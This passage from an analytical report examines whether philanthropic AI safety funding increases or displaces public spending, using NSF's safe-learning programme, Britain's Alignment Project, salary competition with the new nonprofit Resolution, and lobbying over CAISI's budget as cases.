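Graff Zivin based this on spending data and more than 40 interviews with university leaders, researchers, foundation staff and former heads of science agencies. The interviewees can describe cases in which public money followed private money, but they can't observe what the agency would have done otherwise. Some work for foundations and so have an interest in the answer. For the spending data, Graff Zivin searched grant descriptions in nonprofits' tax returns for keywords and found about $130 million for ten critical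 technologies, including AI, between 2010 and 2020. This is probably an undercount, because the descriptions are very short and many early returns are missing. Even a complete count would show only what foundations spent, not whether agencies followed them.

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, one of the most productive surveys in astronomy, fits the pattern. It started with an $8 million grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, and governments and philanthropists have now funded it for more than 25 years. But philanthropists never left the funding entirely to governments, and public agencies might have paid for a similar survey without the foundation's grant, perhaps later.

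De-risking can also reduce public spending. Suppose a research programme would cost an agency $20 million and be worth $100 million if its central idea works, and a foundation pays $2 million for a pilot that will show whether it does. The effect depends on what officials thought beforehand:

- If they gave the idea a 10% chance, the programme was worth $10 million to them on average and they would not have paid for it. The pilot succeeds one time in ten, and the agency then spends $20 million. Public spending rises by $2 million on average, so k is +1.
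- If they gave it a 30% chance, the programme was worth $30 million on average and they would have gone ahead without a pilot. The pilot fails seven times in ten and saves the agency $20 million each time. Public spending falls by $14 million on average, so k is −7.

The second pilot is still useful because it stops the agency from wasting money, and the field loses nothing if the agency spends the savings on better AI safety research. Ten years ago, when hardly any officials were considering the field, most philanthropic grants were probably closer to the first case.

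Graff Zivin's idea of a handover also depends on the government having the bigger budget. In AI safety, the donors' budget is far bigger, so CAISI could take over only a tiny part of the work they have started unless its budget grew enormously.

### The National Science Foundation's programme

In February 2023, after a year of negotiation, NSF invited proposals for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning. The call, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers. The call also named Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, as a partner. Good Ventures normally funds the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so the two probably made a single contribution, leaving NSF to pay $15 million.

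NSF kept control of the awards. Open Philanthropy could watch the review process and read proposals, unattributed reviews and panel summaries, but it had no vote, and its staff could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. Open Philanthropy probably had more influence on the subject of the programme, which NSF described as building on the partners' joint goals. The call's list of failures to prevent included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central concern of alignment research. NSF also sought ways to examine the internal logic of trained models. It excluded work that would improve safety only as a side effect of better performance and, more surprisingly, work on protecting systems from attackers.

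NSF made 11 awards in the first round, worth $10.9 million, slightly more than the nine awards and $10 million it had planned. Most funded research on robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods of safe learning. A team at the University of Virginia, for example, would look for rare but realistic situations in which autonomous vehicles fail. Only two projects were explicitly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, was to develop safeguards for systems like ChatGPT. The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, was to check and enforce safety constraints on what AI systems generate.

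The choice of projects partly reflects who the grantees were. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of them came from control theory, research on computer-controlled physical systems, or formal methods, which use mathematics to check that a system meets its specification. The report came out of a meeting at the University of Pennsylvania of grantees and other researchers, including specialists in machine learning theory and language models whom the organisers invited to add perspectives that the grantees lacked.

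NSF also chose grantees from the second call in 2024, although its budget fell that year and it had promised the money only if funds were available. The Computing Research Association called the cut "particularly bitter" on its policy blog (*NSF FY2025 Request*, 2024). An agreement with an outside donor may have made the second round harder to cancel. But AI was popular with officials, so NSF might have protected the programme anyway.

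### Was NSF's share new money?

NSF's $15 million was new to AI safety only if NSF would otherwise have spent it on something else. The year of negotiation is the best evidence that it was new. A researcher who welcomed the call also described Open Philanthropy's support as essential to creating it. That opinion is informed, but supporters of a partnership have reason to credit the donor generously.

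However, NSF already had programmes that could have paid for similar work. Michael Littman, who directed the NSF division for information and intelligent systems, described several to Federal News Network, including Robust Intelligence, which covers the power and limits of the main algorithms behind AI. NSF listed the division's core programmes alongside Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in a presentation on its work on AI risks. A control theorist who wanted to prove that a drone would not crash could probably have applied to one of these core programmes instead.

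We can't tell from NSF's total spending whether this happened. The agency funded more than $800 million of AI-related work in fiscal 2023, according to GovCIO's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. The public share of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was about $7.5 million a year, less than 1% of that, so NSF could have moved the whole amount from existing AI programmes without visibly changing the total.

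NSF would probably have funded some of the work on robots and vehicles anyway, since the grantees came from established fields. The Harvard project is more likely to be new work. The $15 million almost certainly did not increase funding for science as a whole, because Congress sets NSF's budget and there is no sign that it gave NSF more because of the partnership.

NSF also does not appear to have run a dedicated AI safety programme without a partner since then. The call covered only fiscal 2023 and 2024, and NSF has archived it. Researchers can still apply to the core programmes. Some teams from the second round may have money until about 2028, because the larger grants could last up to four years.

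Participants in the 2025 workshop called for a dedicated research programme. They argued that safety research is a good subject for government agencies to fund because it is hard to make money from, so AI companies give it less priority. They were still asking for a programme two years after the first call, which suggests that the partnership had not led to a permanent one. In July 2025 the White House also called for public funding in this area, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. But by then NSF was facing proposals to cut more than half of its budget, so the lack of a successor programme doesn't show that its officials lost interest.

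### What the $5 million bought

If all of NSF's $15 million was new to AI safety and the gift caused NSF to spend it, k is 15/5, or +3, and the field gained $20 million. If NSF only relabelled money that would have gone to the same research anyway, k is 0 and the field gained $5 million.

Both calculations assume that the philanthropic $5 million was also new. But Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, so it might otherwise have given the money to other AI safety researchers. In that case the field gained only whatever NSF added:

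| Where the $5 million would otherwise have gone | Gain if NSF's share was wholly new ($m) | Gain if NSF's share was wholly relabelled ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside AI safety | 20 | 5 |
| Other AI safety grants | 15 | 0 |

The public announcement would have been the same in all four cases.

If a fraction s of NSF's money was new, k is 3s, so k is +1 if a third of the money was new. If NSF was ready to run the $20 million programme alone, the gift replaced $5 million of public money and k is −1, which is worse than relabelling. The long negotiation makes this unlikely.

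A donor who joins a public programme also gives up the choice of projects. Let q be the value to the donor of a dollar awarded by NSF, compared with a dollar that the donor awards directly. Giving $5 million directly is worth 5 to the donor. Giving it through NSF is worth

q(5 + 15s),

which is more than 5 only if

s > (1/q − 1)/3.

If the donor thinks NSF's choices are half as valuable as its own (q = 0.5), the partnership is the better option only if more than a third of the public money is new. If q is 0.25, the partnership just breaks even when all of the public money is new. Open Philanthropy's main concern was advanced AI, and most of the first awards were for other kinds of system, so its q may have been well below 1. It could still have valued the partnership for other reasons, such as making AI safety respectable among academics.

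A researcher could measure s much better than this by listing the people who won SLES awards and looking up their earlier NSF grants. The awards are easy to find because NSF told applicants to begin the title of every proposal with "SLES". If the winners already had NSF money for nearly the same work, and the core programmes made fewer awards on those topics in 2023 and 2024, NSF had probably relabelled much of its share.

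Rejected proposals would be even more informative. If most of the rejected teams soon won money from NSF's core programmes for the same projects, the new programme added little. NSF has the records to check this, and Open Philanthropy had access to the proposals. The winners' later success would be much weaker evidence, because NSF chose researchers who were already strong.

### Britain's Alignment Project

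In Britain, the government started the Alignment Project and then invited private funders to join. AISI launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project would offer grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and venture capital from private investors for companies working on alignment.

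The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was already giving out grants by then. Its *Grants* describes its first scheme, which funded 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI risks, and a Challenge Fund that opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000. Another public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had its own AI safety programme. British public money for AI safety research therefore didn't depend on the Alignment Project's partners, though those partners may have made larger grants possible.

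The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shortlisted 101 and announced awards to 60 in February 2026, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI announced another £12 million at the same time, bringing the total to £27 million, or an average of £450,000 per project.

These are the partners and the amounts that the announcements give:

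| | Partners at the launch | Joined by February 2026 | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, Canadian AI Safety Institute | Australian AI Safety Institute | None |
| Companies | AWS, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft | OpenAI £5.6m; AWS up to £5m in credits |
| Nonprofits and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | None |

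In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), described the project as "a funding consortium" but did not say how much each member contributed. OpenAI gave £5.6 million (21%) of the £27 million total, so public bodies can have paid at most £21.4 million, or 79%. If the total includes all of the AWS credits, that limit falls to £16.4 million, or 61%. The true public share is lower still because Microsoft and others also contributed. Some of the public money came from Canada and Australia. These figures are not enough to work out the philanthropic share.

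#### Which money followed which

AISI committed first and private funders followed, so the project is mainly evidence that public money influences private giving, not the reverse. Schmidt Sciences describes itself as joining a collaboration that AISI leads, and the government asked other philanthropists and companies to take part.

Even this effect is hard to measure. Suppose public bodies paid £18 million and everyone else paid £9 million. If none of the £9 million would otherwise have gone to alignment research, each public pound attracted 50p. But Schmidt Sciences already funds AI safety, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their own safety teams. If all £9 million would have gone to alignment research anyway, the public money attracted none of it and only changed who chose the projects.

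The project may also involve a little crowding in. Australia's institute joined in the same announcement as OpenAI and Microsoft, and the private partners may have helped attract it. But Australia could just as easily have been following Britain and Canada.

OpenAI's contribution was at least well timed. OpenAI explains in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant pays for more "already-vetted" projects in the current round and does not affect how AISI chooses them. At an average of £450,000 per project, the £5.6 million pays for about 12. AISI had announced the first £15 million seven months earlier, so it could not easily have withdrawn its own share when OpenAI joined. This grant came from a company and is not philanthropy, but a foundation could also reduce the risk of crowding out by waiting until an agency has committed its money and has more good proposals than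 it can fund.

However, waiting does not ensure that the next round will happen. In February 2026, both the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the UK government said that a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI had closed applications and written on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

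AISI gave no reason there. It may have preferred schemes it could run without 15 partners, or had too few staff to support another round, since its researchers help shape the projects. Officials might also have thought £27 million was enough for the time being, in which case the private money would have displaced some later public money. Nothing published supports that explanation over the others. The partners' £12 million went into a larger first round but did not secure a second.

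AISI asks applicants to its Challenge Fund to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is a sensible requirement for a project, although every applicant has a reason to say they meet it. It can't show whether AISI's own money is new to the field, because AISI could use money that the Treasury would have given to AI safety anyway to fund a project that nobody else would have paid for.

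### Did philanthropy supply the people?

If philanthropy prepared the field for governments, some of the people who built the public institutes should have trained with philanthropic funding. There is little documented evidence of this. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as a senior adviser until he joined the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The entry shows that the institute hired an outside expert on alignment, but not who had funded his earlier research.

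AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff. The former employers it advertises are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, so at least some of its senior staff came from companies. Foundations may have supported some of them earlier in their careers, which a list of employers would not show. Some staff have also left AISI for a nonprofit.

Philanthropy has a clearer link to the people who advise the government. Buck Shlegeris, who sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, is the chief executive of Redwood Research, and Coefficient Giving is a major funder of Redwood. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is also on the board, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, is one of the project's 60 grantees. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small, which is one reason an agency benefits when donors make the field bigger.

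The grantees fit the theory less well. AISI's awards cover mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computing. The examples it highlights include projects led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, and by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. NSF's grantees came mostly from established branches of engineering and computer science. Both agencies funded some successful academics from other fields, who did not need AI safety donors to train them. In these two programmes, donors may have done more to make alignment a recognisable research subject than to supply the people who study it.

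Training people raises public spending only if agencies have money for staff they can't otherwise hire. If AISI can pay for 120 technical staff but finds only 110 who are good enough, one more qualified applicant increases public spending by one salary. If it already has more good applicants than posts, the new one takes somebody else's place and spending stays the same, although AISI may do better work. Alexander Berger's remark that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff suggests that unfilled posts are a problem for at least some of them.

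## Competition for the same researchers

Philanthropy can reduce what a government gets for its money even if nobody cuts the public budget. Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce. When donors pay for more of them, employers bid up salaries, and an agency with a fixed budget can then afford fewer people. The measure k would still be 0 in this case, because it counts only dollars.

### Research money and scientists' pay

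Goolsbee (1998) argues in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that a significant part of any increase in US federal research spending ends up as higher pay for scientists, because most research spending goes on salaries and the supply of scientists grows little when pay rises. Using survey data on wages, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Studies that ignore this rise in pay may overstate the effectiveness of government research spending by 30–50%.

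*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* reports no such pay rises for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. This makes it less likely that something else was raising every engineer's pay. The article also quotes Goolsbee on employers who got no federal money, such as computer manufacturers, which have to pay their own engineers more when the government funds more research by electrical engineers.

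In AI safety, donors provide most of the new money, and public agencies, like the computer manufacturers, have to compete for researchers with the employers it funds. The mechanism is the same whoever the new employer is, but Goolsbee's percentages may not apply to AI safety. Evidence from other rich countries suggests that public research money also increases the number of people employed in research, so the supply of researchers is not completely fixed.

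### A worked example

Suppose the supply of research labour is

L = w^ε,

where w is pay and both L and w start at 1. The elasticity, ε, is roughly the percentage by which supply grows when pay rises by 1%. If all the money goes on pay, total spending is

E = wL = w^(1+ε),

and therefore

w = E^(1/(1+ε)) and L = E^(ε/(1+ε)).

If ε is 0.5 and total spending rises by 50%, E is 1.5. Pay rises to 1.5^(2/3), or 1.31, times its previous level, and research labour rises to 1.5^(1/3), or 1.14, times its previous level. An agency whose budget has not changed can then hire 24% fewer people (1/1.31 = 0.76).

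The loss is smaller when more people are willing to enter the field:

| Elasticity (ε) | Pay | Total research labour | Staff a fixed budget can hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50% | 0% | −33% |
| 0.5 | +31% | +14% | −24% |
| 1 | +22% | +22% | −18% |
| 2 | +14% | +31% | −13% |
| 5 | +7% | +40% | −7% |

Suppose that employers spend $300 million a year on safety researchers, including $100 million from the government, and donors add $150 million. If ε is 0.5, the government's $100 million then buys what $76 million bought before, a loss of 16 cents for each donated dollar. The other existing employers lose as well. The field as a whole gains research that would have cost $43 million at the old salaries, less than a third of what the donors paid.

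The government could instead raise its budget to keep all its staff. Its bidding would push pay up further, to 38% above the starting level, and it would have to spend $138 million. That would make k about +0.26, which looks like crowding in, although the government would be doing no more research than before.

Philanthropic spending on AI safety may grow by about $1.25 billion this year. That would raise total spending by 50% if donors, governments and companies together had previously spent $2.5 billion, but nobody has a good figure for the companies. Donors will also spend some of the money on computing, which doesn't raise salaries directly, and many of their commitments cover several years.

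### Training programmes and AI research tools

Junior and senior researchers differ too much for a single elasticity to describe both. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that AISI hires strong junior people much more easily than senior ones. A graduate student can move into AI safety fairly quickly, but becoming a senior researcher takes many years. The upper rows of the table therefore probably describe senior researchers, at least for the next few years, and the lower rows junior ones.

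Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, asked whether governments should subsidize the supply of scientists or the demand for them. Donors face the same choice. If training programmes increase the number of people willing to work at any given salary by 20%, the 50% rise in spending raises pay by 16% instead of 31%, and the agency loses 14% of its staff instead of 24%. To keep pay level, the programmes would have to increase supply by 50%, matching the rise in spending. They also need experienced people to teach, so they may worsen the shortage of senior researchers at first.

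AI research tools could help the agency in two ways. If donors spend half of their new money on computing to run them, the total salary bill rises by only 25%, and the agency again loses 14% of its staff. The tools also make each researcher more productive. An agency that loses 24% of its staff can do as much research as before if those who remain each produce 31% more, provided it can afford the computing.

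But AI tools may make senior researchers more valuable. Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving left AISI to start, says AI systems still lack the judgement to decide which experiments to run or which theorems are worth proving. It plans to automate much of its research and wants experienced people to direct the work. If other organisations do the same, demand could shift from junior researchers, whom agencies can easily hire, to senior researchers, who are harder for agencies to hire.

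### The founding of Resolution

Irving had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI in April 2024. In 2026 he co-founded Resolution, originally called Sequent. Two of the other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. The remaining four came from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. More members of AISI's team have joined since, but Resolution did not say how many.

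Resolution has its main office in Berkeley, California, and some researchers work remotely from London and Melbourne. It wants stronger reasons to expect that AI systems far more capable than people will behave as intended, and it thinks AI companies neglect the theory this requires. At its launch it planned to have 40–80 staff within two years. A July job listing, *Operations Staff* on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, described an organisation growing to more than 60 people in six months.

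Resolution had initially hoped to raise $100–150 million. Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far, gave it $160 million six weeks after their first conversation. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on a combination of successful hiring and computing needs. This condition is sensible for a funder that doesn't want money to sit unused, but it also gives Resolution another reason to outbid other employers.

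### What Resolution and its competitors pay

Resolution says its pay is "well above nonprofit and academic norms" but won't match the shares AI companies give their staff. Its advert for philosophers, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, lists five salary levels, from $236,000 to $930,000. Someone who can lead a large area of research would probably start on $451,000.

AISI pays much less. *Sub Team Lead*, its advert for someone to run its research on controlling AI systems, offered up to £145,000, or about $195,000. That is less than half of what Resolution would probably pay a research leader, and slightly less than the $198,000 Resolution offered operations staff. Part of the gap reflects location. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* listing gives a senior engineer's salary at Resolution as $451,000 in person and $270,000 remotely.

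Other employers of safety researchers also pay more than AISI, including METR, in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and the AI companies, in an alignment advert from Anthropic and in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026):

| Employer | Role | Pay in 2026 adverts |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Control sub-team lead | $141,000–195,000 |
| METR | Researcher | $250,000–450,000 |
| Resolution | Research scientist | $236,000–930,000 |
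| Anthropic | Alignment role | $315,000–340,000 plus shares |
| OpenAI | Alignment researcher | $250,000–445,000 plus shares |

Resolution's highest salaries exceed those in the two company adverts, but the companies probably still pay more once shares are included. The companies were also competing for these researchers long before Resolution existed. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that the companies are drawing professors and students out of universities. Philanthropy is therefore not the main reason that AI researchers are expensive.

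Pay at nonprofits seems to be rising. METR advertised $158,000–365,000 for research scientists in 2024, and the bottom of its range has since risen by 58% and the top by 23%. But METR has merged several kinds of job into one advert, so the two ranges are hard to compare, and it may have raised pay in response to the companies. Nobody has measured how much of the increase in pay comes from philanthropy.

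Nonprofits may still be AISI's closest competitors. Many people join AISI because they want to work on AI risks outside a company, and accept lower pay to do so. A nonprofit that pays $451,000 offers them the same kind of work without as large a pay cut. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has brought top technical people into government despite its lower salaries, but faces growing competition from American nonprofits and other public bodies.

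At its launch, Resolution said that a shortage of experienced researchers who could found new organisations was one of the bottlenecks to spending the available money. It acknowledged that it "may contribute to this shortage" by recruiting the same people.

### Keeping staff in government

In the worked example, the agency raises salaries and employs fewer people, but a real agency may have a pay scale that stops it from matching market salaries. It will then have vacancies, and the unspent salary money may go back to the finance ministry. If it does, public spending falls and k becomes negative, although nobody decided to cut the budget.

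In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute advertised a post on its alignment team outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital and data staff, because the job needed highly specialised knowledge. But the salaries in the table suggest that such exemptions have closed only part of the pay gap.

There is little evidence on how many people leave the institutes. The main source is a remark by Alexander Berger, reported by TNW, that institutes in Britain and the United States have trouble keeping staff. He gave no figures. His foundation funded Resolution, so he is well placed to know about the problem, but its grants may be adding to it. The institutes could publish how many technical staff leave each year, where they go and how many candidates turn down offers because of pay. These figures would show whether the institutes lose more people to nonprofits or to companies.

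Irving's departure is weak evidence that money draws people out of government. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called AISI his favourite job so far and said he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He told 80,000 Hours that living in the United States was better for his partner. He stayed on as an adviser and encouraged experienced researchers to apply for his old job. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he also argued that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments, because the companies already have so many that one more adds less there.

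AISI would therefore probably have lost him as a full-time employee even without the grant. He had announced the new organisation before Resolution announced the money. But he and his co-founders could reasonably expect large grants, and if none had been available he might have joined a company or started something much smaller. The case is less clear for the colleagues who followed him, and they have not given their reasons publicly. Coefficient Giving's money may have drawn them out of government, or it may have kept them from going to AI companies.

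### What AISI lost

The AI Security Institute (AISI) still had an alignment group in October 2026, when its *Current openings* listed a vacancy there. The page also listed a separate team that tests how well alignment methods hold up, and AISI was inviting interest from possible research directors. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), Henry de Zoete became director in August, and AISI spoke of "rapid growth" under his predecessor.

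The vacancy in the Alignment group was for someone to lead work on how AI agents could cause harm and how to prevent it. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) started building a team for this work in February, it described the new team as working alongside the alignment team. AISI may have moved the new team into the group after the departures. If so, the group could be as large as before but do much less of the research that Irving's colleagues did.

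AISI has not published a budget for its alignment team. The government has promised the institute as a whole more money, and in September AISI's *Control Red Team* job advert still described the institute as the best-funded team of its kind in the world. Job adverts tend to flatter the employer, so this is weak evidence, but there is no sign that the government cut the budget because Resolution existed.

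AISI did not expect to repeat the Alignment Project, which funded outside researchers, in 2026. This may have been because the people who ran it had left. If so, Resolution's hiring displaced public grants as well as public staff, at least for a year, though AISI could still have spent the money on other AI safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder anyway, to avoid overstretching its technical staff.

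The research has mostly moved, and it will probably grow. Resolution plans to employ dozens of people and publish most of its work quickly, so British officials can read the results without paying for them. Being outside government and the AI companies may also help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 461* that organisations like Resolution are independent enough to raise the alarm if the leading companies do something dangerous.

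Other parts of Irving's job are harder to do from Berkeley. He told 80,000 Hours that working inside government had put him close to policymakers and national security officials. Being part of government also helped AISI reach other countries, because governments sometimes listen only to other governments. When AISI presented work by groups such as METR alongside its own, foreign officials paid more attention than they would have if those groups had approached them directly. Part-time advice from Irving can replace only some of this.

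AISI's junior staff may also lose mentors. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recommended the institute to people early in their careers partly because experienced researchers would mentor them. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need much mentoring, and it acknowledged that this could reduce their opportunities. It may make grants to other organisations and is looking for ways to support younger researchers. If nobody trains them, moving senior people from AISI to Resolution could make experienced researchers even scarcer in a few years.

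## Advocacy for public budgets and suspicion of the donors

Donors can also pay people to ask for public money. A campaign for a larger appropriation costs much less than the research it might lead the government to fund, so it could attract more public money per dollar than any research grant. But a campaign draws attention to whoever paid for it, and legislators who distrust the donors may come to distrust the research.

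Suppose a campaign costs C dollars and raises the chance of an extra X dollars of public money by p. On average it attracts pX dollars, so

k = pX/C.

In 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for about $17 million more for CAISI. A $1 million campaign for an increase of that size has a k of +1 if it raises the chance of success by just 6 percentage points. But philanthropic research grants are so much larger that even slight crowding out would cancel the gain. At a k of −0.01, this year's $1.8 billion would displace $18 million of government spending.

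US tax law largely stops private foundations from paying for lobbying on particular bills. Foundations can still pay for the research that lobbyists cite, and rich individuals can give to advocacy groups directly.

### What lobbying did for rare diseases

The best evidence on whether lobbying moves research money comes from medicine. In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat compared lobbying by disease groups with NIH funding for 955 rare diseases, such as cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease, between 1998 and 2008. They used keyword searches to work out the funding for each disease, and their appendix compares the results with NIH's own figures for 33 of them.

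Lobbying seems to work through the reports that congressional committees publish alongside spending bills, which describe how agencies should use the money. A report may urge NIH to support research on a particular disease, which is called a soft earmark. According to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*, diseases whose advocates lobbied got more soft earmarks, especially when scientists had made progress on the disease or more people were dying of it.

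NIH then appears to respond by inviting proposals on the topic. Hegde told the Wall Street Journal that NIH has to pay attention to what appropriators want because it depends on them for funding (NYU Stern, *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding*, 2014). Soft earmarks were related only to grants made through these targeted invitations, which account for less than a third of NIH's grants, and not to grants for projects that scientists proposed themselves.

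Hegde and Sampat estimate that 3–15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases results from lobbying and earmarks together.

It is unclear how much of this was due to lobbying. Groups lobbied more for diseases that did more harm, and lobbying was more closely associated with changes in funding where the scientific opportunities were better. A breakthrough could give patients a reason to lobby, Congress a reason to mention the disease and NIH a reason to fund it, even if none of them influenced the others. The difference between the two kinds of grant is the best evidence that lobbying had some effect, because a breakthrough alone should also have brought in more grants for scientists' own proposals. But NIH may invite proposals because it thinks a disease is ready for more research, so the difference could have arisen without lobbying.

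Even if the effect were entirely causal, it would not mean that NIH spent more in total, because a soft earmark only affects how the agency divides its budget. Hegde and Sampat also think lobbying doesn't necessarily distort public science and may do some good, since officials can learn from it where research is needed or likely to succeed.

### Why AI safety is harder to lobby for

Patient groups speak for people who are already ill, some of whom vote in the districts of the politicians they visit. AI safety research is supposed to protect everyone, mostly from harm that has not happened yet. This year's break-ins by AI agents did have some victims, but they were companies, which don't form a movement when they lose data.

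Disease groups also have no real opponents, although they compete with one another for money. In AI, by contrast, a well-funded part of the industry campaigns against the policies that many safety advocates want. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has an advocacy arm called Build American AI. In a New York Post article reposted on bubbles.town, the arm's executive director, Nathan Leamer, said that a "huge ecosystem" was promoting fear of AI and did not care whether America fell behind.

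The industry is divided, though. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Companies that oppose regulation may still want the government to have good tests and standards, because these can make it easier to sell AI systems to cautious customers. Asking for a bigger budget for CAISI is probably easier than asking for a law that restricts AI companies.

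### How CAISI kept its $10 million

In March 2024, Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) up to $10 million. It provided the same amount for fiscal 2026, although the institute's parent agency had faced a large cut.

The administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million in fiscal 2026. It complained that NIST had funded teaching materials that promoted a "radical climate agenda", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A House subcommittee rejected the request and proposed increasing the budget by nearly $123 million. The final bill passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

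The statement that accompanied the bill provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so Congress did not guarantee CAISI any particular sum. NIST doesn't seem to have given CAISI less, however, since it used $11 million as CAISI's starting point when it presented its plans for 2027.

Like the soft earmarks for rare diseases, these instructions appear in documents that accompany a spending bill. They are stronger than the earmarks because they include amounts and Congress directed agencies to follow the statement.

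In 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that advocates on AI policy, organised a letter supporting a larger NIST budget. Two dozen advocacy groups, universities and AI companies signed it. MacKenzie cited the letter in ARI's announcement of the House vote, *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, and welcomed the increase in NIST's budget from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion.

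That increase did very little for NIST's own research. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, divide the agency's budget as follows, in millions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Manufacturing programmes, buildings and repairs | 299.8 | 340.0 | 124.8 | 299.8 |
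| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Projects that members of Congress chose, such as construction for outside organisations, account for 96% of the 2026 increase in NIST's budget. Money for NIST's own laboratories fell by $13 million. Members had an obvious reason to approve a larger budget that contained so many of their projects, regardless of what ARI told them.

ARI's campaign may have helped protect CAISI's $10 million, but there is no evidence that it did. The leading appropriators gave other reasons for the bill. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate committee, emphasised American competitiveness, and her House counterpart, Tom Cole, mentioned the need to counter China's investment in research. Showing that the campaign mattered would require an earlier draft that gave CAISI less, and some sign that the letter or a meeting with ARI persuaded someone to raise the amount.

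### Who paid for the campaign

The campaign counts as crowding in only if AI safety donors made it possible, and it is also unclear whether they paid for it. ARI names no donors in its letter to Congress or its announcement of the 2026 budget. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, also helps lead Public First Action, but Anthropic's $20 million went to that group, not ARI. Some signatories of ARI's letters are clearly linked to philanthropy, such as FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that has received grants from Coefficient Giving.

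### The request for 2027

The administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal. NIST would use some of the money to test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese models.

On 21 April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to the leading House appropriators to ask for more money for NIST and CAISI. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the software company Workday and a software industry trade association. They did not request a specific amount. Most of their argument was about American technological leadership, but they also asked for work on interpretability and on measuring the risks of AI systems.

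The letter almost certainly came too late to influence the president's request. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), part of the same presidential budget, is dated 3 April, and agencies agree their figures with the White House before publication. Earlier lobbying by ARI or others could have influenced the request, as could the administration's own interest in Chinese AI, which can be explained without philanthropy.

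Congress has not yet decided whether to agree:

- The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). It would give NIST $1.3 billion.
- The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own bill on 12 November. The summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives NIST $1.1 billion and mentions AI, but has no figure for CAISI.
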